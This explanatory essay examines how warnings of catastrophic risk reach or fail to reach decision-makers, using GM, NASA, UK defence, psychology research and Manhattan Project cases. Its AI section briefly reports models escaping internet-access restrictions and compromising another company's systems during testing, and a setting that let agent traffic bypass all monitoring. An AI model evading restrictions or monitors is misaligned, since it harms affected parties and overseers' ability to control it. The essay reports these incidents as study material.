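# How Warnings of Catastrophe Reach, or Fail to Reach, the People in Charge of Dangerous Technology

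## What does it mean for a warning to reach the people who decide?

The people who build a dangerous technology seldom make the final decision on whether it goes ahead. Engineers and scientists see the test results and unusual readings, but the ultimate decision-maker is whoever can stop or change the project, such as a president, a launch authority, a chief executive or a board. What the engineers and scientists know has to pass through managers, committees and officials to reach that person or group.

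A warning does not always reach the people who decide. When General Motors began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, its engineers knew that the ignition key could slip too easily out of position, stalling the moving car and cutting its power steering and power brakes. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) reports that they identified the defect in 2005, that it caused 13 deaths, and that the company ordered a recall only in February 2014. It also cites a newspaper report that the directors never received the internal reports on the switch. GM's chairman, Tim Solso, quoted in DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, said that the chief executive, Mary Barra, and two other senior leaders learned of the safety problem only after colleagues had decided on the recall.

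### Why a tail risk is hard to report

A tail risk is a harm that people judge unlikely but so large that it matters even at a low probability. A catastrophic risk is a tail risk of mass death or disaster-scale damage. Investigators could count the Cobalt's crashes, but a tail risk may leave nothing to count until it is too late. Anyone who reports one has to argue without a past accident to point to, and the argument quickly turns into a dispute about probability.

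Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant at 1 in 100 a year, and the plant's manager puts it at 1 in 10,000. If an explosion would kill a thousand people, the engineer's figure implies an average of ten deaths a year, and the manager's implies one every ten years. That difference is large enough to determine whether the plant should close. Experience will not settle the disagreement soon enough to be useful. Ten years without an explosion are about 90 percent likely if the engineer is right and 99.9 percent likely if the manager is right, so a decade without one should barely change either estimate, though the manager will probably feel vindicated.

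The losses from a halt are also easier to see than the benefits. A halt costs money or delays a launch, and whoever orders it has to answer for the loss within weeks. If it prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, so an engineer whose warning saved a thousand lives looks much like one who raised a false alarm.

### Five steps, and where the Cobalt warning stopped

For a warning to change anything, five things have to happen:

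1. Somebody notices a danger.
2. Somebody judges it serious.
3. Somebody passes it on to a person with more authority.
4. The decision-maker understands it.
5. The decision-maker acts on it.

The warning at GM failed at the second step. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers knew about the stalling but did not consider it a safety issue (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). Those who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would not deploy once the key had turned to the "Accessory" position. So the company's committees spent their time on whether a repair was cost-effective. This failure did not require subordinates to keep bad news from their bosses, which would have been a failure at the third step.

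Later the difficulty moved back to the first step. In 2006 the engineer who had originally approved the substandard switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so investigators could not see why older cars had so many more accidents than newer ones. GM staff had begun to recognise the airbag failures by 2007. By 2011 they knew there was a pattern and that the switch might be the cause. They did not understand that the part had changed until 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. The recall took another ten months. According to Valukas, people outside the company had connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007.

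The fourth step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A director may read a warning on page 140 of a board pack and still not realize that anyone thinks the product could kill people. Afterwards, it is much easier to prove that the director received the warning than that they understood it.

### Never arrived, arrived weakened, overruled

When a project goes ahead despite a warning, people tend to say that the leaders "ignored" it. The word covers three different histories.

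Some warnings never reached the people who decide. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions*, a notice for the agency's own staff, acknowledges mishaps in which people inside and outside the agency held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. In the best-known example, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that those who decided to launch did not know the engineers still opposed it. The remedy in such cases is a channel to decision-makers, preferably one that does not depend on a single manager's goodwill.

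In other cases the warning arrives in weakened form, and the decision-makers hear about the topic without learning of the danger, much as GM's committees took up the stalling problem as a question of cost. A new hotline would not have helped them, since the subject was already on their agenda. It helps if the decision-maker talks to the person who first raised the concern, or at least gets the warning in that person's own words, including the reasons and the uncertainty.

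Sometimes the decision-maker receives the warning intact and overrules it. Better communication does not help in this case. Overruling a warning is not always a mistake, since most warnings about unlikely events do not come true, even when the estimate behind them is sound, and somebody has to weigh them against everything else. The useful safeguards govern who may overrule a warning and on what terms. NASA (2023), for instance, requires its independent technical officials to agree that a safety risk is acceptable before a programme accepts it. Where human life is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their official spokesperson, must also formally agree. If the decision-maker still goes ahead for bad reasons, the remaining check is someone outside with the power to intervene.

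It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these happened, and the parties have a stake in the answer. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of building a corporate defence against criminal charges and of leaving out documents that, it said, showed GM's highest management did regard stalling as a safety defect. Valukas's team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and checked their accounts against company documents, but GM had commissioned the work. The disagreement affects the remedy as well as the blame, because better reporting lines would have helped if GM's leaders lacked the information, but not if they already understood the danger and tolerated it.

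### The layers in between

In a company, a technical employee usually takes a concern to a team lead, who may take it to an executive. Above the executive there may be a safety committee, then the chief executive and the board, with a regulator outside the company. Government programmes have similar lower layers but have a minister or president at the top.

The number of layers a warning must pass through matters by itself. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the chain of engineering authority at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which has eight ranks, from a project's lead systems engineer through branch heads, division chiefs and directors up to the Administrator. A concern raised at the bottom must therefore be passed up seven times. If each person independently passed on nine in ten serious concerns, fewer than half would reach the top.

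AI companies have fewer ranks, and those ranks are newer. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models based on the company's risk assessments. Staff who suspect that the company is breaking the policy can report to this officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, and prompt notice if the company substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. These reports cover breaches of the policy, not every danger. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group can fast-track an urgent report while its chair coordinates with the company's leaders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of such policies, gave OpenAI 25 percent for escalation because OpenAI describes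 the process but not what anyone would do about the risk.

British defence has one of the more explicit chains. After a 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, the armed forces began to name individuals who are personally responsible for the risk to life in a dangerous activity. These "duty holders" sit at four levels (Delivery, Operating, Senior and Executive), each with direct access to the one above. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), a risk must go to the Secretary of State if nobody can reduce it to a level that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The head of the relevant part of the ministry normally takes it to the minister, but a Senior Duty Holder may go directly if time is too short. Meanwhile the activity should stop, unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational reason to continue.

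An engineer's warning can reach a committee that has influence but cannot decide what to do about it. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), the Defence Safety Committee can question senior leaders and order closer examination of a risk, but it cannot decide how to reduce the risk or fund the work. Those decisions belong to the senior leaders, to the executive committee above them and, where necessary, to the Secretary of State. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the safety committee, owns the principal safety risk and heads one of the four areas whose leaders the committee is supposed to challenge.

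### Four ways to raise an alarm

Escalation, dissent and whistleblowing differ in who speaks, to whom, and what has to happen first, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

| Route | Who speaks | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Anyone with a concern | Someone with more authority to act on it | At any time, including before a decision |
| Formal dissent | Someone who disagrees with a technical decision and puts it on record | Someone above the person who overruled them, who must answer | After a decision |
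| Whistleblowing | Someone who knows of danger or wrongdoing | Someone outside the normal reporting line, inside or outside the organisation | Often when the normal line has failed or is itself the problem |
| Incident notification | The organisation | A public authority | Within a time that the law sets, once something dangerous has happened or come to light |

Escalation needs no special procedure, though an organisation can create an escalation channel, which is an agreed route with named recipients and usually a time limit. Formal dissent involves much more procedure. At NASA, a dissenter must ask for the disagreement to go on record. The two sides then jointly write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, and present the dispute together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, and an official who rejects the dissent must explain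 why to the dissenter and to those higher up.

The procedure is meant for serious cases, which Hyde and colleagues separate from the daily disagreements that a project should settle itself. They complain about "churn", in which people contest a decision for months but nobody files the dissent that would force an answer. The procedure also calls for a clear, sound rationale backed by data. That requirement is reasonable for most engineering disputes but awkward for tail risks, where the lack of data may be what worries the engineer.

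A formal channel may also go unused. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed the channels through which staff at six US agencies can challenge policy. It reported that many employees called them a waste of time and feared retaliation, and it found few public cases in which a dissent had changed anything. Successes may stay private, though, and because these channels deal with policy rather than safety engineering, the findings do not apply directly to a programme like NASA's.

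Incident notification avoids the problem of individuals being afraid to speak up, because the duty to report falls on the organisation. But somebody must still recognise what the reports mean. US carmakers report deaths and injuries to the government under Early Warning Reporting. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM's reports showed deaths and injuries from the ignition switch as early as 2004, ten years before the recall.

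### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers compare them with older hazardous industries because the work is complex, few outsiders have the expertise to check it, and a failure could do enormous harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and consider nuclear power the closest parallel for rare catastrophes. They acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risk can seem unclear by comparison, and that critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons have a point, because those weapons involve centralised control and clear physical constraints that AI lacks.

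Measurement is probably the weakest part of the analogy. A reactor engineer can report a pressure or a temperature against an agreed limit. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. It revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". An employee who believes a model has crossed such a threshold first has to argue about where the threshold is. The older industries have such disputes too, but they usually have more failures and test results to argue from.

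Outside supervision is also newer. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a federal bank regulator is continuously present at the largest banks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first assessor to work inside a frontier AI developer and examine its internal systems came from the evaluation group METR in March 2026 and worked alone for three weeks. Anthropic's chief executive has since committed to ongoing access. Some of the danger now arises before any product exists. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got past restrictions on internet access and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

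A quarterly report to a board may describe a system that staff have already replaced. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy between late February and early July 2026. Developers also change their models, tools and monitoring so often that Charnock and colleagues doubt a one-off inspection can give lasting assurance.

Even the first of the five steps, noticing a danger, works differently at AI developers, because it depends partly on the automated monitors that watch their AI agents. At Anthropic, METR's assessor found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed all monitoring. Until someone tested for that, employees had no alarm to pass on.

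## Why do warnings weaken on the way up?

An engineer who judges a danger serious still has to pass the warning to a manager, who passes it to another manager. Many people dislike giving bad news or fear the consequences for themselves. Others leave out the doubt when they summarise the warning, or have an interest in making it milder. After a lucky escape, everyone in the chain can also come to believe there was little to warn about. Researchers have studied each of these mechanisms, but mostly in ordinary offices and in laboratory experiments with students, where nobody faced a catastrophe.

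### Reluctance to carry bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news that is not their fault. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, volunteers who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once for news, which was very good in one version of the experiment and very bad in the other. A man working for the experimenters then walked in, posing as Lester.

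*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of 36 volunteers told a man that he had a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also told him so, compared with only 26 percent when it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Most of the volunteers with bad news left out the part that made the message urgent, much as a manager might tell a board that engineers are "looking at" a valve without saying why.

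Two years later Tesser, Rosen and a colleague found that the reluctance to give bad news depends on who is listening. Everyone passed on good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When the listener was a bystander, 85 percent said whether the other person's news was good or bad. By the same logic, an engineer may talk freely to colleagues about a dangerous design but say nothing to the manager whose project it is.

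The effect replicates well. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 165 participants give a friend or a stranger the score from a fake test, and timed how long they took to begin. People waited longer when the score was low, and friendship made no difference. In the recordings, the messengers cast doubt on the test only when the score was low. Engineers who report an alarming reading and add that the sensor may be faulty could be doing the same thing, although sometimes the sensor really is faulty.

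Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants deliver test results and told some of them that the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror. Only those who thought they were visible delayed the bad results, which suggests that people put on reluctance in order to look considerate. Dibble (2017) came to a different view in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, which asked students to imagine telling a close friend an exam result. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. Fear of upsetting the friend best predicted reluctance, which was about the same whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. A written or anonymous channel should therefore remove much of the problem if Bond and Anderson are right, but may not help much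 if Dibble is. Dibble's students only reported how they thought they would feel, whereas Bond and Anderson observed what people did.

People who expect to be resented for bringing bad news have good reason to. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found in eleven experiments that people dislike innocent bearers of bad news, even when the news is the result of a random draw. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected, as a warning about a tail risk nearly always is, and weaker when recipients knew that the messenger meant well.

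Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. According to a 1971 study that Dibble cites, workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

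We can't tell from this how large the effect would be in an expert facing a catastrophe. Unlike a student volunteer, an engineer has a professional duty to speak and may know some of the people who would die, which should make silence harder. But the engineer also has to defend a judgement that could be wrong, and depends on the manager for promotion, while the student will probably never see the recipient again. A formal duty does seem to matter. When Head and colleagues had students play middle managers and told them to pass on budget decisions, the students favoured face-to-face meetings for the refusals. They were giving the news to subordinates, though, which is much safer than giving it to a superior.

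### Fear and futility

Reluctance to upset someone can affect a single conversation, but whole workforces can also keep quiet. In *Organizational silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management at New York University, argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems. In their account, colleagues compare notes and come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it will not change anything. They expected silence to be worse in centralised organisations and in those where managers differ demographically from their staff.

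As evidence for that paper's theory, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a magazine's survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in full-time jobs and asked whether they had ever felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them, and 34 said yes.

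| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 people |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

People could give more than one reason, and many mentioned their own inexperience or the company's hierarchy. They cited retaliation less often than the fear of being labeled, the fear of damaging relationships, or the belief that speaking up would change nothing. A rule that forbids managers to punish people for speaking up would therefore leave most of these reasons in place. It is hard to see how any rule could stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer.

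Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 suggested that their colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A chief executive may therefore hear nothing about a problem that many employees know about.

The 85 percent figure counts people who had kept quiet at least once, so it does not measure the share of concerns that went unspoken. The interviewees were part-time business students, mostly early in their careers, recalling events at banks, consultancies and similar firms. Their most common unspoken concern was a colleague's or boss's competence, and over a quarter mentioned pay. Some said they could raise problems with a specific task but not wider questions about the organisation. A technical hazard probably begins as a problem with a specific task and becomes a wider question about the organisation when fixing it would delay the whole project.

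Fear need not feel like fear. Across four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a procedure or project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
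- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People who hold these beliefs may never consciously weigh the risk. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that silence sometimes comes from "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. When the danger is a rare catastrophe, an engineer who waits for solid data may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

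In later research, Morrison and two co-authors ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in employees' silence. Its effect was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. But an open supervisor can only help with the first step, because the supervisor then has to take the warning to someone else.

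### Summaries that drop the doubt

A warning can also weaken when nobody is afraid. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. The next person up cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how much to trust the person who did it.

Suppose engineers at a chemical plant test 40 relief valves and three stick, all during the coldest week. Nobody has tested the valves in a hard frost. The team lead writes that the valves worked in 92.5 percent of tests and that work continues. The plant manager's monthly report lists pressure relief as "amber". Neither has written anything false, but the director who reads "amber" cannot tell that the failures came with the cold, or that the valves might all stick at once when the plant needs them.

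March and Simon did not regard this as misconduct, and an organisation could hardly do without it, because a chief executive cannot read every test result. But a summary usually keeps the best estimate and drops the reasons for doubting it, and with a tail risk those reasons may be most of the warning. The director may also take the summary's brevity as a sign of confidence.

Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani (1986) studied how ordinary staff distort what they report to their superiors, surveying more than 300 employees across eight ranks of a large public utility, according to The Decision Lab. They asked about four habits: passing on only some of the information received, stressing some parts of a message while shortening others, withholding useful information, and changing the content. Employees distorted less when they trusted their supervisors and found them supportive, and more when they were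 unsure what their own job required. Anonymity probably made the answers more candid, but people can only report the distortions they notice, and someone who writes "amber" in good faith may not count it as one.

### Managers with something to lose

The people in the chain often don't want what the decision-maker wants, although the discussion so far has assumed that they roughly do. A project manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to make a danger sound smaller, and the decision-maker knows it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information can still get through when both sides know that their interests conflict. They assumed that the sender faces no direct penalty for what they say and that the receiver cannot check it.

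Suppose danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The chief executive wants precautions that match the danger, such as 40 units for a danger of 40. The manager knows the true level but always prefers 10 units fewer, because delays come out of the project's budget. Both dislike large departures from their preferred level much more than small ones.

Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, and the chief executive wants units of precaution equal to the danger, while the manager wants 10 fewer. If the chief executive took reports at face value, a manager who saw a danger of 80 would report 70. A chief executive who expected this would add 10 to every report, so the manager would report 60 instead. No precise report can be believed, but a rough report of "below 70" or "above 70" can be. The chief executive responds with precaution at the middle of the reported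 range, which is 35 units for "below 70" and 85 for "above 70". At a danger of exactly 70, the manager wants 60 units, which is 25 away from either response, and so has no preference between the two reports. Below 70 the manager prefers to give the low report, and above 70 the high one, so the manager reports truthfully in both cases.

The cost falls on dangers just under the line. A danger of 65 gets the same 35 units as a danger of 5. The bigger the conflict, the less the reports can distinguish:

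| How many fewer units the manager wants | Most detailed report the chief executive can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact level |
| 5 | 0–53, 53–87 or 87–100 |
| 10 | 0–70 or 70–100 |
| 25 or more | Nothing |

The model also applies to engineers with a reputation for caution. If the sender always wants 10 units more than the chief executive does, the dividing line moves to 30. The chief executive can then believe a reassurance, but every danger from 30 to 100 produces the same alarm. Engineers known as worriers therefore can't convey with words alone that this time the danger is serious. They can if they have something the chief executive can check, such as a test result, because the model covers only claims that can't be checked.

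People in laboratory experiments are more honest than the model predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that senders revealed more than their interests called for, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. The messages still became less informative as the two sides' interests diverged. Several older field studies that Milliken and colleagues review suggest that subordinates filter information most when they badly want promotion and distrust their supervisor, but the findings are inconsistent.

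Companies may have a reason to forbid the obvious remedy, which is to let the engineer talk to the chief executive directly. Guido Friebel and Michael Raith explained why in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004). In their model, a manager recruits and trains subordinates, and the owner might replace the manager with a subordinate who turns out to be better. If subordinates can talk to the owner, a weak manager has reason to hire people who are even weaker. Making all communication pass through the manager removes the threat of replacement, so the manager can safely hire good people.

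So a ban on going over the manager's head can benefit the whole company, though this argument is about recruitment, not safety. A channel that carried only technical concerns might avoid the problem, but in practice these are hard to separate from criticism of the manager. Telling the chief executive that a design is dangerous often implies that the manager who approved it made a mistake.

### Near misses read as proof of safety

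Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University found that near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, often weaken warnings, even though they give engineers evidence to point to. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students as well as NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. All the participants read about the manager's decisions, but the mission succeeded in some versions, narrowly escaped failure by luck in others, and failed in the rest. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed.

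In a second set of experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants made the risky choice themselves, running a simulated rover whose wheels could fail. Everyone saw the failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A risk register that records only probabilities could therefore stay the same while the people who rely on it become more willing to take risks.

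A safe flight justifies some reassurance, but it is weak evidence of safety, as ten years without an explosion were at the chemical plant. If a part came back damaged, the estimated risk should probably rise. Over many such flights, people can gradually come to accept an anomaly because it has not yet caused a disaster, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.

Experts are susceptible too. The NASA staff in the 2008 study knew about space missions, although the mission they were shown was invented. Another study, described in a press release on Newswise, tested both experts and members of the public. People who had escaped flood damage by luck saw less risk than others did, despite information that the risk was high. The flood example is closer to a real decision than the on-screen rover exercise, but buying flood insurance is still very different from stopping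 a weapons programme.

A near miss does not always reassure people. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the next danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened may become more careful. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm had made residents less willing to evacuate for the second.

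So the wording of the first report probably matters a good deal. "The backup system worked" and "only the backup system was left" can describe the same event, and the people who write the report often look better in the first version. Tinsley, writing later about why organisations fail to learn from near misses, accepts that poor leadership is sometimes to blame but says that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

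### The arithmetic of layers

As with the eight ranks at Goddard, modest losses at each level add up quickly. If a warning has to pass through five levels and each passes it on with a probability of 0.8, it reaches the top with a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Nobody in the chain has to be especially timid or dishonest for most warnings to be lost.

Sending the same warning up a second, independent five-level chain raises its chance of getting through to about 55 percent, because the chance that both chains fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45 percent. Removing two levels from the original chain does nearly as much, raising the chance to 51 percent.

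A warning can also arrive in a much weaker form, which this sum ignores. If an engineer puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100 a year and five managers in turn halve the figure to allow for excessive caution, the board hears 1 in 3,200. Each manager might defend the adjustment as common sense.

The calculation also assumes that one person passing on the warning makes the next person no more or less likely to do so. This is often false, because people in the same company share a bonus scheme and a launch date, and the same lucky escape may have reassured all of them. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* proposes that unspoken beliefs about the risk of speaking up can also spread through a team.

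Suppose instead that half of all warnings are welcome and always get through, while each level passes on the unwelcome half with a probability of 0.6. The average across all warnings is still 0.8. Overall, 54 percent now reach the top, more than before. But only 8 percent of the unwelcome ones do, and these are likely to include the warnings that would stop a project.

A second route through similar people adds little in this case, raising the overall figure from 54 to 57 percent and the figure for unwelcome warnings from 8 to 15 percent. It would help much more only if it ran through people who lose nothing by passing on bad news. Even then, both routes depend on an engineer deciding to speak.

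## Did nuclear weapons scientists' warnings reach generals and presidents?

American nuclear weapons scientists and engineers raised concerns more than once. In 1942, scientists asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but the question stayed almost entirely among them. In 1945, some scientists objected to dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning, but their objection reached the War Department too late to matter. From 1974, engineers told the government that some of its hydrogen bombs might go off by accident, and they waited about sixteen years for someone to act.

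### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer led a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, on how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight other participants, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat more air, so the reaction might spread around the world.

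Bethe doubted from the start that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously and soon traveled to Michigan to raise it with Arthur Compton, who oversaw the work and could have halted the bomb's design. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, whose account appears in HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), Compton said that all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of such a catastrophe.

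Bethe made the first calculations, and Konopinski and Teller continued them at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the fullest version in 1946, in a secret report numbered LA-602. Their reasoning resembles that for an ordinary fire, which spreads only if each burning patch gains heat faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, so they fuse only when moving extremely fast. When two do fuse, the fragments share their energy with the electrons in the hot air. Those electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to X-rays that they escape, and the burning patch cools.

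Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei react every time they touch. Even then, they calculated, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air grew hotter, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if it burned with perfect efficiency. The first bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. X-rays leaving so large a volume of hot air would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that this would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

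On the last page they were less sure, writing that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and that further work was "highly desirable". The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test, and by then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. HotAir incorrectly places the report six months before the first test. The scientists who approved that test relied on earlier work, apparently including an unpublished report from 1943. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

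The best-known figure, about three in a million, is probably the least reliable. Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded that figure, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Such a threshold is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop at the slightest chance. LA-602 also gives no probability and only compares heat gained with heat lost. After another scientist revived the fear in 1975, Bethe objected that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe said that Konopinski's papers had put the question "really at rest".

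Bethe was right about the physics. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that even the oceans could not burn unless they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that igniting them would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons. But physicists can overlook a reaction, as the designers of an American hydrogen bomb did in 1954 with one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. In 1945, the chance of a similar mistake was probably larger than any risk the physicists could calculate.

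The people above the scientists seem to have heard little about the fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew of it by the eve of the first test at the latest. He later recalled being annoyed that Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the project's senior civilian overseers, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. No known document shows that anyone told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, or Presidents Roosevelt and Truman about the risk.

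In March 1946, before an underwater test in the Pacific, Groves received a letter from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who feared that the bomb might ignite the water. Bridgman thought the case for running even the slightest risk was "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he worried more that the public would turn against science if the scientists seemed careless. It is unclear whether the letter changed anything.

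The best defence of the scientists' silence is that a president could not have checked the calculation. But if Buck's account is even roughly right, Compton also decided how small a chance of ending human life was acceptable, and his expertise in physics gave him no special authority to decide that.

### The petition that Truman never saw

By the summer of 1945 many of the scientists worried more about what the government would do with the bomb than about whether it was safe to test. In his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who signed the petition, recalls meetings in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the political implications of atomic energy.

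On 11 June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would set off a nuclear arms race. Compton took it to Stimson's office with a covering note, in which he objected that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save. Within days a panel of four scientists, including Compton, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. So officials did consider the committee's main proposal, but there is no evidence that Truman read the report or knew how strongly the committee's members felt.

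Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American bomb project, wanted to reach Truman in person. EBSCO describes draft letters and a meeting with James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945. When this failed, Szilard wrote a petition. The first version, finished on 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* quotes the petition's description of the bombs as "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities".

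The next day Szilard sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter, he pointed out that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). The same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard, looking for grounds to act against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

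The final version, *Petition from Leo Szilard and Other Scientists to President Harry S. Truman* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and asked for less than before. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and it told him that the "fateful decision" was in his hands. Seventy people signed, including Szilard.

The petition had to go up through the project's hierarchy. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers. The order to use the bomb went out the next day. Nichols passed the petition to Groves, who, according to the Nuclear Museum, did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret while Truman was still abroad. According to the museum's *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson had seen it when the bomb destroyed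 Hiroshima on 6 August.

The Nuclear Museum says the delay was deliberate, because Groves thought such meddling endangered the project and tried to keep the petition from reaching Truman. The only approved route to the president therefore went through the man who objected most strongly to the message, so sending a second copy the same way would not have helped.

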